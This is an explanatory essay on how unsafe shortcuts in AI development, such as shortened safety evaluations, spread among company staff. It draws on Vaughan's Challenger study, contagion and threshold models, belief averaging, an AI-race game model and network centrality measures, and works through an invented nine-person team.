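# How unsafe practices and norms spread through the communication networks of AI development teams

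## How AI development teams communicate, and what counts as an unsafe practice

Engineers and researchers who build AI systems learn much of their job from one another. A written procedure may list the safety steps required for a new model, but colleagues teach a newcomer which steps people take seriously and which they skip when time is short. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied how such habits take hold at work, mostly outside AI, in hospitals, refineries, railways and NASA. Their vocabulary is fairly easy to apply to AI companies, but their findings may not hold there.

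A typical safety step is an evaluation, a test a company runs to find out what a model can do, such as whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had recently given its testers just days for this work. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that testing of GPT-4, an earlier model, had taken six months.

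Here is an invented example of how a second team might pick up such a habit. A team at an AI company plans two weeks of evaluation, stops after one, and ships on the announced day. An engineer on another team sees the launch message in the company chat and wonders how they made the date. Over lunch, a friend from the first team explains that they ran only the short version of the test suite, that no problems turned up afterwards, and that the manager who signed off didn't seem to mind. A month later, the engineer's own team has a deadline and might do the same.

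People shared three things at that lunch: knowledge of the shortcut, the belief that it is harmless, and the belief that colleagues accept it. Someone can pick up one of these without the others. An engineer can know how to skip a test and still think it reckless, or think it harmless and still expect a reprimand. How to stop the habit therefore depends on why people follow it. Evidence of past failures might persuade someone who believes a short test is harmless, but it will do little for someone who already thinks the short test dangerous and goes along because everybody else seems to.

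### Shortcuts, norms and ties

An unsafe shortcut is a way of working that omits or weakens a safety step, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Halving the length of a safety evaluation, for example, is an unsafe shortcut even if a manager approves it. An unsafe shortcut doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because some safety steps are badly designed and can be dropped with little added risk. Anyone who claims this about a particular step should have to show it.

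A norm is a shared sense of how colleagues behave or ought to behave. Social psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, what people usually do, from the injunctive norm, what people approve of. "Most teams here run the short suite" is a claim about the first, and "nobody will think worse of you for it" is a claim about the second. The engineer at lunch heard about one team and one manager, which is weak evidence for either claim, but someone with no other information may well generalise from it.

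The nodes of a communication network are the people in an organisation, and its ties are the lines of contact between them. AI agents that read and write messages in a team's channels can also count as nodes. Formal ties follow the organisation chart and the reviews that company rules require. Informal ties are advice, chat and friendship. In the invented case, the manager's sign-off ran along a formal tie, but the explanation ran along an informal one, over lunch, so a researcher who mapped only the organisation chart would have missed it.

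### The channels inside an AI company

Outsiders rarely get to see these ties at work. *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) is a first-hand account by an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and wrote it three weeks after leaving. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that he had not seen such detail about OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else. French-Owen describes the account as his own view, and it is friendly to the company. He describes no skipped evaluation, and says that more people worked on safety than readers of the company's critics might guess. The account is useful here for what it shows about how information passes between people at OpenAI.

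Reporting lines are the most formal channel. When French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though one existed later. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around whatever showed promise. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, by which point roughly 70% of his colleagues had joined after him. People that new have little history of their own to compare a practice with, and where managers hand down few plans, they probably learn much of how to work from nearby teams.

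Almost all communication ran through the chat program Slack; French-Owen recalls about ten emails in his whole time there. Senior executives regularly joined in. When an executive comments in an open channel, people several levels down see it at once, and they also see when the executive says nothing about a shortcut somebody has mentioned. The company kept a handful of separate workspaces with different permissions, which limited how far messages reached. French-Owen also recalls that when demand for company merchandise brought down the online shop, an internal post circulated with instructions for placing an order by sending data straight to the shop's server. This workaround wasn't a safety matter, but it shows how fast knowledge of a shortcut can spread through written instructions. It doesn't show whether readers thought the workaround was acceptable.

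Shared code is a more unusual channel because it can spread a shortcut without changing what anyone knows or believes. If an engineer sets a common testing tool to run 100 test questions by default instead of 1,000, every team that uses the tool inherits the weaker test. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single giant repository, without style rules that applied to everyone, and French-Owen saw perhaps half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues. This duplication limits how far one bad default can spread.

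In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it joins the shared code. If the reviewer approves a change that disables a slow test, the author learns that this is acceptable, and the approval usually leaves a record that other engineers can find and cite. Similarly, in a release review, people outside the team decide whether a model may ship, and each approval of a thin evaluation makes the next one easier to ask for. Contractors who test models or prepare data may work for several teams or companies, so they can carry habits across boundaries that employees rarely cross. They also depend on their client for the next contract, which could make them slow to object.

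Employees cross those boundaries when they change jobs. French-Owen describes many engineers moving from Meta, the owner of Facebook, to OpenAI, and says core parts of OpenAI's infrastructure reminded him of Meta's. Someone had rebuilt TAO, one of Meta's in-house systems. Engineers also moved quickly between teams within OpenAI. When the team building Codex, a coding agent, asked for help before its launch, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. French-Owen saw engineers bring software designs with them. They could bring testing habits too, but he gives no example of this.

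### How a departure from the standard becomes normal

Communication channels explain how a second team hears of a shortcut, but not why the first team stopped worrying about it. The standard source on that question is *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan's study of how NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's rocket boosters.

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The seals had already eroded on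 14 of the 24 earlier missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

A presidential commission portrayed NASA managers as having knowingly gambled and broken their own rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the case as an example of organisational misconduct, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how that plan failed. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had complied with them. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every later flight. The commissioners took waiving to mean ignoring, but a NASA waiver was a signed document, issued after an extra review, that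 allowed an exception.

She then used an archive of more than 122,000 pages to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, and found a repeating sequence. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next shuttle came back safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, or a little more. The engineers who later opposed the final launch had written some of these assessments. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong.

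Two conditions kept the process going. The first was what Vaughan calls the culture of production, in which budget cuts and launch schedules made compromises between cost and safety an ordinary part of an engineer's work. The second was structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps the seriousness of a problem from the people who could stop it, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Reviews at the lowest level involved thick packets of charts and arguments that could last all day, but by the top level only two pages and ten minutes remained, and the doubts had dropped out. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, and that the internal safety organisation depended on NASA for its money and authority and could not run its own tests.

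Everybody at NASA knew about the erosion, and the belief that it was harmless moved up through the formal ties. A company can therefore share knowledge of a problem widely without sharing any alarm about it. The case also shows why a definition of unsafe shortcuts cannot depend on whether rules were broken, because at NASA the paperwork was in order.

Vaughan's evidence is unusually rich because the commission could force the release of documents that companies normally keep private. But she chose a single case, one that ended in disaster. An organisation that accepted similar anomalies for years without an accident would leave no such archive, and without those cases nobody can say how often normalization ends badly. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had accepted debris from foam insulation for years, fits the same pattern. It is only partly an independent test, though,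 because it involved the same agency and Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated it. Others have since applied the idea to hospitals and refineries, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on the normalization of deviance or of risk in high-risk industries other than AI. They searched four databases in February 2021 and narrowed 147 results to 33 papers, 14 of them on healthcare. The behaviour in these papers is more like everyday shortcuts than what the Challenger files describe. For example, clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken to free the operating room sooner, and firefighters skip safety checks before entering a damaged building. Pressure to produce came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, and the absence of bad consequences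 was a recurring theme across industries.

Some of the papers bear directly on how a practice passes from person to person. Trainers sometimes teach new staff the shortcut as if it were the procedure. Supervisors let deviations pass because work goes faster, and when a senior person takes the shortcut, others seldom challenge it. Groups that have little contact with one another can also drift towards separate standards. There is a passage on alarms, too, which may sound familiar to software engineers: people who hear too many false ones stop responding. (At OpenAI, French-Owen recalls, the automated tests on the main body of code broke more often than one might expect, and a run could take half an hour. He doesn't say that anyone ignored them.)

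The review is weaker evidence than its total of 33 studies suggests. By its own count, 21 of the papers rely on secondary data rather than new data, and seven of the "remaining 13" are case studies, though 21 and 13 add up to 34. One person coded the papers for themes, and the review describes the model built from those themes as preliminary and untested. The review is a good guide to what safety researchers believe about shortcuts, and it offers plausible mechanisms, but it doesn't measure how often one worker's shortcut leads another to take it.

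### Spread or common cause

A practice spreads between teams when one team's behaviour changes because of another's. This is hard to measure because two teams can adopt the same shortcut due to a common cause, such as a shared deadline, without either influencing the other.

Shared deadlines can easily look like contagion between teams, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all quarters contain a major deadline for every team. Each team skips a certain safety step with probability 0.6 in a deadline quarter and 0.1 in any other quarter, and teams don't influence each other. Overall, a team skips the step in 35% of quarters. Any two teams both skip it in 18.5% of quarters, the average of 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.1. If one team skips the step, the chance that another skips it in the same quarter is therefore 0.185 / 0.35, or about 53%. An observer who didn't know about the deadlines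 might well conclude from the rise from 35% to 53% that shortcuts are contagious. But within deadline quarters the effect disappears, because the second team skips the step 60% of the time whatever the first team does.

French-Owen describes several conditions that could lead to this mistake. Codex went from first lines of code to public launch in seven weeks, with work running until eleven or midnight most nights, and he felt pressure across the company. He also saw unconnected teams arrive at the same ideas, and three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before the company settled on one. Engineers who can independently invent the same product could also independently decide to skip the same test. Two of the engineers from Meta might also share a habit they both learned there, without ever having spoken to each other at OpenAI. In that case the habit did spread from person to person,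 but earlier and through Meta's network.

Timing and contact between teams help distinguish a shortcut that spreads from person to person from one caused by a deadline. A shortcut that spreads should appear in teams at different times, and sooner in those with ties to a team that already uses it. One caused by a deadline should appear at about the same time even in teams that never talk, and should fade once the deadline has passed. Both causes will often be present. At NASA, budget pressure affected everyone, while each accepted flaw also served as a precedent for the next. A deadline may explain why a team first halves the length of its evaluation, but not why the evaluation is still that short in a later quarter with no deadline.

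## Mathematical models of how a practice spreads

If a shortcut passes from person to person, the pattern of ties should determine who adopts it and in what order. Modellers work this out by recording who has ties to whom, choosing a rule for when a person adopts the shortcut, and applying the rule one step at a time. The rule matters at least as much as the network, and an example with a team of nine is enough to show why.

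In this invented team, A, B, C and D train models, and each has a tie to the other three. F, G, H and I evaluate models and are also all tied to one another. E is an engineer with ties only to D and F, so anything that passes from training to evaluation has to go through E. The team has 14 ties in total.

### One contact or several

In a simple contagion, a person can adopt a practice after contact with just one adopter. Suppose that in this team such contact always leads to adoption, and that A finds a setting that makes the slow safety tests finish early. B, C and D adopt the setting at the first step, E at the second, F at the third, and G, H and I at the fourth. The shortcut reaches the whole team even though there is only one tie on each side of E.

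Now suppose that people adopt only after two of their contacts have done so, which makes the shortcut a complex contagion. A and B start it. C and D have ties to both and adopt at the next step. E then has one adopting contact, D. E's only other contact, F, has no adopting contacts, so neither E nor F ever adopts, and the shortcut stops at four adopters.

A joint project might add three ties between the groups: C–F, D–F and D–G. F then has two contacts who use the shortcut, C and D, and adopts it. E and G adopt it next because both have ties to D and F, and then H and I copy F and G. All nine have adopted it after four steps. No two added ties would have been enough.

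The idea comes from *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), which qualified the sociologist Mark Granovetter's claim that whatever people pass on travels further through weak ties, meaning acquaintances, than through close friends. Acquaintances tend to link distant parts of a network, so news travels fast through them. Centola and Macy agreed about news and disease, but argued that people want confirmation from several others before they do something burdensome, risky or controversial. The spread of such behaviour therefore depends on the width of a bridge, the number of ties that join one neighbourhood to the next. On a ring-shaped network where people know only those near them, a practice that people adopt only after *a* of their contacts have adopted it needs a bridge of a(a + 1)/2 ties. That is one tie for a simple contagion and three when people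 need two adopting contacts, the same number that the nine-person team needed.

The rule counts sources, not exposures. If D mentions the shortcut to E every day for a month, D still counts as one source.

Centola and Macy also ran simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, replacing some of the local ties with random ones. For a simple contagion, adding random ties sped up the spread. When people needed two adopting neighbours before they adopted, a moderate number of random ties helped, but once random ties made up more than about 10% of the total, the practice almost never spread widely. When people needed three, the limit was about 3%. Each run reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%.

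This matters for companies that move staff around quickly, as French-Owen says OpenAI did. An engineer who changes teams creates a long tie, which spreads knowledge of a shortcut but gives the new team only one person vouching for it. Two engineers who move together, like the pair who joined the Codex team before its launch, could both vouch for it. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review chapter, notes that wide bridges usually consist of strong, clustered ties, but such clusters can also form online between people who live far apart.

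### Which shortcuts fit which model

Centola and Macy list four reasons why people might wait for several others to adopt a practice before adopting it themselves, and all four could apply to safety work. One is credibility. A colleague's claim that the short test suite catches as much as the full one is easier to believe once a second team has tried it. Another is legitimacy, since the first people to skip a step are more likely to look reckless than those who follow. The third is that what people gain or lose by joining may depend on how many have already joined. If most teams skip a review, managers may stop leaving time for it in the schedule, and anyone who still does it falls behind. The last is emotion, which builds when people are together, perhaps late at night in the week of a launch.

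Simple contagion should fit shortcuts that are easy, private and apparently harmless, such as a command that turns off a slow test. Complex contagion should fit steps for which a named person could take the blame, such as shipping before an evaluation is finished. Knowledge of a shortcut can spread by simple contagion even when its use spreads by complex contagion. The whole company may know within days how a team avoided the full evaluation, while almost nobody outside that team has done the same. Neither model covers orders. If a manager tells a team member to run the short test suite, one contact is enough to spread the practice, whatever the team member thinks of it.

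The spread also depends on whether people who keep to the procedure influence their contacts. If they do, a person may respond to the share of contacts who have adopted the shortcut rather than the number. Suppose everyone in the original team adopts it once half of their contacts have. E now adopts the shortcut, because D is one of E's two contacts, but the spread stops at F, because only one of F's four contacts has adopted it. Centola and Macy point out that, for this reason, a well-connected manager may be among the first to hear of an innovation and among the last to adopt it.

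All of these examples assume that people follow their rule exactly. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges Centola and Macy on this point and concludes that long ties do speed up the spread when adoption is noisy. The nine-person team shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone needs two adopting contacts, but that a person with only one still has a 10% chance of adopting each week, and that nobody who adopts the shortcut later drops it. E then takes ten weeks on average to adopt, and F takes another ten. The first of G, H and I adopts about four weeks later, and the other two follow. The whole team has adopted after about six months, whereas without noise the shortcut would never have spread past D.

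Centola and Macy had also tried random variation and found that random ties still slowed complex contagions. They attributed this partly to adopters dropping out again when few people around them had adopted. So the disagreement may depend partly on whether people go back to the full procedure. They might well go back after skipping one review under pressure, but probably not after changing the default in a testing script.

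### When people's thresholds differ

The examples so far assume, unrealistically, that everyone needs to see the same level of participation from others before joining in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already dropped that assumption. It defines a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join in before doing so too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

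His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0, who will riot alone, breaks a window. That sets off the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

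More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds vary little, almost nobody riots. As their standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A company that knew only that its average engineer was quite reluctant to skip an evaluation would therefore know little about what the engineers would do as a group. It would also need to know how many would skip one without seeing anyone else do so, and how many would follow after seeing one or two others.

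Chance also affects the outcome. Granovetter imagines a city with the evenly spread thresholds of the first crowd, from which groups of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the groups contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain exactly one starter and nobody who would join after seeing just one person riot. So about half of the groups end with at most one rioter, even though the city's mix of thresholds would produce a full riot. Two offices of the same company could similarly end up with opposite habits without any difference in management or culture.

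The model represents social ties as weights. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50% watches a crowd in which 48 people have rioted and 52 have not. If everyone counts equally, the proportion is 48% and the person does not join. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and each friend counts double, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

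A threshold describes what someone will do, not what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews that the sociologist David Matza held with delinquent boys, most of whom did not approve of their crimes or even much want to commit them. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. An engineer who thinks the short test is dangerous and runs it anyway may be in the same position. Granovetter also points out that if people hide what they have taken up, others whose thresholds have been passed don't know it and don't act. Employees probably hide some shortcuts for fear of a reprimand, which would slow the spread of those shortcuts but also keep colleagues from hearing about any that went wrong.

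### Averaging beliefs

Contagion models treat adoption as yes or no, but a belief about risk can change by degrees. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model for this in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate, such as the chance that the full evaluation would catch a serious problem that the short one misses. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their contacts'. If people are all linked, directly or through others, and give some weight to their own view, their estimates converge on the same value.

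Suppose the nine people give equal weight to themselves and to each contact. A then averages four numbers, D averages five and E averages three. The final consensus is a weighted average of the nine starting beliefs. Each person's weight in it, called their long-run influence, is proportional to their number of ties plus one. Those sums add up to 37, so D and F each have an influence of 5/37, A and the other five members of the two groups each have 4/37, and E has 3/37.

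One can check this for each tie. A gives D's belief a weight of 1/4, and a quarter of A's influence weight of 4/37 is 1/37. D gives A's belief a weight of 1/5, and a fifth of D's influence weight of 5/37 is also 1/37. Each tie passes the same amount of influence in both directions, so another round of averaging leaves the influence weights unchanged.

If D is sure that the longer evaluation catches nothing extra and everyone else thinks there is a 10% chance that it catches something, the team settles at about 8.6%. If E is the one who is sure, the team settles at about 9.2%. E has the least influence on the final belief despite being the only link between the groups. Other measures of a person's importance in a network rank E quite differently.

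Groups can take a long time to agree. Suppose the training group starts at 0%, the evaluation group at 10% and E at 5%. They will eventually agree on 5%, but after the first round the gap between A and I shrinks by only 5% per round, and it takes 15 rounds to halve. This fits an observation in the papers Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, that groups with little contact can drift towards separate standards. In a company where teams change every few months, the groups might never reach consensus.

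*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) examines whether the consensus would be correct. In this version of the model, each person's initial belief is the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average. Golub and Jackson prove that beliefs approach the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks towards zero. When all ties run both ways and people give their contacts equal attention, this fails only if somebody's ties remain a fixed share of all ties however large the group becomes. When attention is unequal, a small group that everyone listens to can also keep beliefs from approaching the truth. Senior executives who post regularly in a company's chat could well be such a group.

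People in DeGroot's model also fail to notice repetition. If A tells B, C and D about a launch that went well after a short evaluation, and B and C pass the story on to D, D has heard about one launch three times, which a careful reasoner would count once. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv with networks of just three people. Participants updated their beliefs fairly well in some situations but did worse with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

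The result about large groups also depends on individual errors cancelling out. If everyone's first impression is too optimistic for the same reason, averaging does not remove the optimism.

### How uneventful skips reassure people

The record of past skips can make everyone too optimistic. Suppose that skipping a check causes visible harm 1% of the time, independently on each occasion. Then about 61% of teams that skip the check 50 times would see no visible harm (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

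Skipping a precaution 50 times without harm is only weak evidence that skipping it is safe. A risk of 5.8% per skip would still produce 50 harmless skips in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.942^50 is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the risk is therefore about 6%. To bring the bound down to 1%, a team would need about 299 harmless skips in a row. By the same arithmetic, the 14 earlier shuttle missions that came back with eroded seals were consistent with a risk of losing nearly one such flight in five.

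The bound covers only harm that people notice. A shortened evaluation may miss a dangerous ability that nobody discovers until months after release, if at all. If people notice only one harmful skip in five, the same clean record is compatible with a true risk of about 29%. The calculation also assumes that every skip carries the same risk, but conditions can change. Challenger launched in colder weather than its engineers thought safe, and skipping a test on a more capable model may matter more than the 50 skips before it.

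Conversation between colleagues makes this worse. If D hears from A, B and C about the 50 times A skipped a check without incident, and mistakes their reports for three separate records, D will count 150 skips and put the upper bound on the risk at about 2% instead of 6%.

Selective sharing does more damage. Suppose that staff across a company skip a check 500 times and talk about it only when nothing went wrong. If the true risk is 1%, they share about 495 reassuring stories. If it is 10%, they share about 450 and leave out about 50 cases of harm. A listener who takes the stories for the full record will calculate an upper bound on the risk of about 0.6% when the true risk is 1%, and about 0.7% when it is 10%. The second bound is about 15 times too low, and more stories would only make the listener more confident.

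The stories provide almost no evidence about the risk because listeners would hear nearly the same number of them whether the risk was high or low. A listener who knew that colleagues were leaving out the bad cases should hardly change their mind on hearing another good one. The total number of skips and the number that caused harm would be better evidence, so it matters whether a company records skipped steps as well as accidents. Bad cases can go missing even when everyone is honest. Embarrassment or a lawyer's advice may keep an engineer quiet about a skip that went wrong, and few people tell stories about a cancelled launch.

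### A race between AI developers

In the models so far, people copy what is common or believe what they hear. They might also copy whoever seems to be doing well. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of model to AI safety. The players are competing developers, and any two who are linked in the network race against each other and can imitate each other.

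Each developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost 1 unit per round, and an unsafe developer works faster, for example 1.5 times as fast. In each round, two competing developers divide a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing from the market that round. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, which is shared if they tie. A disaster may also wipe out everything an unsafe developer has gained.

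The payoffs below follow from the study's formulas for a race of 100 rounds, with a 50% chance of being found out in each round and a 50% chance of disaster. They are rounded averages per round.

| A developer's own choice | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 76 | 38 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by being unsafe, whatever its competitor does, yet two safe developers get 51 each and two unsafe ones only 38. At this speed, the conflict between individual and group interests arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend towards safety without regulation. Below it, the study rates unsafe development as better for the group, but this comparison includes only the developers' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public.

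In the simulations, each player collects payoffs from races against all of its contacts. Then a randomly chosen player compares its payoffs with those of a random contact, and is more likely to copy the contact's strategy the further ahead the contact is. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran this on networks in which every player races every other, on square grids, and on two kinds of scale-free network, in which most players have few contacts and a few hubs have very many. One of the scale-free kinds also had many triangles, groups of three players who are all contacts of one another.

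Grids gave almost the same results as the network in which everybody races everybody. On scale-free networks, unsafe development was much less common in the short race, especially where there were many triangles, and hubs were more likely to be safe than other players. The team then made some players permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. In the short race, this led many others to become safe. In a far longer race of a million rounds, where market income matters more than the prize, making just the largest hub permanently safe made the whole population of 1,000 safe in most runs. When everybody raced everybody, permanently safe players had very little effect. In the long race on scale-free networks, however, unsafe development sometimes persisted even though safety would have given everyone a higher payoff.

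One of the study's own checks weakens the case for putting a safety-minded person in a company's best-connected position. Hubs take part in more races, so they collect more payoffs, and others copy them because they look successful. When the researchers divided each player's payoff by its number of contacts, scale-free networks behaved much like grids, so the shape of the network hardly mattered. This version is probably the closer match for individual staff, because an engineer with 30 contacts doesn't earn ten times as much from a safe or an unsafe choice as one with three.

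Other parts of the model don't fit employees either. In the race, an unsafe developer loses its own gains if a disaster occurs, whereas inside a company, one engineer's skipped test can bring down a product that careful colleagues also worked on. The model also leaves out managers who can change the rules, and employees who follow a procedure one week and drop it the next.

Imitation of apparent success is the part of these models that applies best to AI development teams. A team that ships on time after a short evaluation looks successful immediately, while any harm may come later or fall on someone else. An engineer who copies the teams that seem to be doing well will then pick up the shortcut without anyone recommending it. The simulations assume how strongly engineers do this and do not estimate it.

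### What the models need from measurement

In the team of nine, an investigator might find that only the four training engineers use the short test suite. This could be because everyone needs two adopting contacts and E has only one, because the evaluation staff would never use the short suite however many others did, or because only the training group had a deadline. These explanations call for different responses. A joint project between the groups could spread the shortcut to everyone under the first explanation but would be harmless under the second. The map of ties is the same in each case, so the investigator can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

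Small differences in thresholds also change the forecast. The shortcut reaches five people if E needs only one adopting contact, and six if F also needs only one. If G does too, the shortcut reaches all nine, because H and I then each have two adopting contacts. A modeller who got three of the nine thresholds wrong by one could therefore predict four adopters when there will be nine.

Granovetter suggests inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt, but admits that this is circular unless one then uses the thresholds to predict something new. The order also often fails to determine a person's threshold. If A and B start together and C adopts a week later, C may have needed two adopting contacts or only one. If H never had an adopting contact and didn't adopt, we can infer only that H needs at least one.

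He describes one real test of the threshold model, which David Dozier did in 1977 using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to 100% accurate. But the test was not quite a forecast, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions began.

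A company could try the same with dated records of when each person first skipped a given step, provided it also knew which colleagues each person had seen skip it. Even then, the thresholds might not apply to the next shortcut. Granovetter treats a threshold as specific to one situation, with its own benefits and drawbacks. An engineer who waited for two colleagues to halve a test before doing the same may wait for five before dropping a review, or may not wait for anyone if the launch is tomorrow.

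## Network measures used to find influential staff

Many companies could map who talks to whom, but few know how many colleagues each engineer must see skip a step before skipping it too. Researchers score people's positions on such a map with centrality measures, which often produce different rankings. For example, in a team of nine, A, B, C and D train models, F, G, H and I evaluate them, and E links the two groups through ties to D and F. E ranks first on some measures and last on others.

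### Ties, distances and routes

Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, found three distinct ideas behind the measures then in use. The simplest is degree, the number of ties a person has. If g(i, j) is 1 when i and j have a tie and 0 when they don't, then

degree(i) = Σ g(i, j), summed over everyone else.

D and F have a degree of 4, E has 2 and the others have 3. Degree covers only what a person passes on directly, so it suits a practice that people pick up from a colleague but don't pass on themselves. It also ranks people correctly by influence in DeGroot's model of averaged beliefs, where a person's long-run influence was proportional to their number of ties plus one.

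Closeness measures how near a person is to everyone else:

closeness(i) = (n − 1) / Σ d(i, j),

where n is the number of people and d(i, j) is the number of ties on the shortest path between i and j. E's distances to the other eight sum to 14, D's to 15 and A's to 20, which gives scores of 0.57, 0.53 and 0.40. Closeness assumes that whatever spreads takes the shortest path. This is what happens if everybody who hears of a shortcut immediately tells all of their contacts.

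Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others:

betweenness(i) = Σ s(j, k; i) / s(j, k), summed over all pairs j and k that don't include i.

Here s(j, k) is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and s(j, k; i) is the number of those paths that pass through i. E is on the shortest paths between all 16 pairs that have one person in each group. D is on the shortest paths between 15 pairs, because A, B and C can reach E and the four evaluators only through D. A is on no shortest path between two other people. Using this measure assumes that every pair is equally likely to have something to pass on, and that whatever they pass on takes the shortest path.

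Betweenness is often used to measure gatekeeping power, but LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* points out that a second channel makes people less dependent on the gatekeeper. If C and G become friends, E's betweenness falls from 16 to 3, because most pairs now have a route through the friendship that is at least as short as the one through E. C's betweenness rises from 0 to 9. If C and G talk only at lunch, a map drawn from email will omit their tie and still give E a betweenness of 16.

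According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Freeman noted that all three measures reach their maximum at the centre of a star. So in a team where everybody deals only with the team lead, it makes no difference which measure a company uses.

### Repeated influence

Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for a tie to someone who is well connected. Each person's score x is proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores:

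λ x(i) = Σ g(i, j) x(j).

One can calculate eigenvector centrality by giving everyone a score of 1, then repeatedly replacing each person's score with the sum of their contacts' scores. After one round, A has 3, D has 4 and E has 2. After two rounds they have 10, 11 and 8, and after four rounds 100, 115 and 76. The scores keep growing, eventually by a factor λ of about 3.18 per round, but their ratios settle, with A's score at about 0.85 times D's and E's at about 0.63 times D's. *Social Network Analysis for Social Neuroscientists* (2019) suggests using this measure to study how people perceive status in a group.

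The numbers in each round also count walks, which are routes along ties that may double back. A has 10 walks of two steps, including one to B and straight back. Katz–Bonacich centrality adds up the walks of every length but gives less weight to longer ones:

KB(i) = q w(i, 1) + q² w(i, 2) + q³ w(i, 3) + …,

where w(i, t) is the number of walks of t steps that start at i. The discount q has to be smaller than 1/λ, about 0.31 here, or the sum grows without limit. With q = 0.25, D scores 4.5, A 3.75 and E 2.75.

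Katz–Bonacich centrality fits behaviour that colleagues reinforce in one another. Suppose each engineer would cut one corner a week working alone, plus a quarter of a corner for each one a contact cuts. D and F then settle at 5.5 corners a week, E at 3.75 and everyone else at 4.75. Each figure is one more than the person's Katz–Bonacich score. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) proved this link in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* for games in which people do more of something when their contacts do more of it.

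Diffusion centrality uses the same sum but stops after T periods:

DC(i) = q w(i, 1) + q² w(i, 2) + … + qᵀ w(i, T).

Here q is the chance that a person who knows a piece of news tells a given contact in one period. The score is the expected total number of times that people hear news that started with i. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, used it to study how word of a new loan scheme spread through Indian villages from the first people told.

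*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2014), a later paper by the same team, explains how the measure relates to the others. With a single period, it ranks people by degree. With no time limit, it equals Katz–Bonacich centrality if q is below 1/λ and approaches the eigenvector ranking if q is higher. For cases in between, the paper suggests setting q to 1/λ and T to the network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two people. The nine-person team's network has a diameter of 4, which gives D a score of 4.7, A 3.9 and E 2.9.

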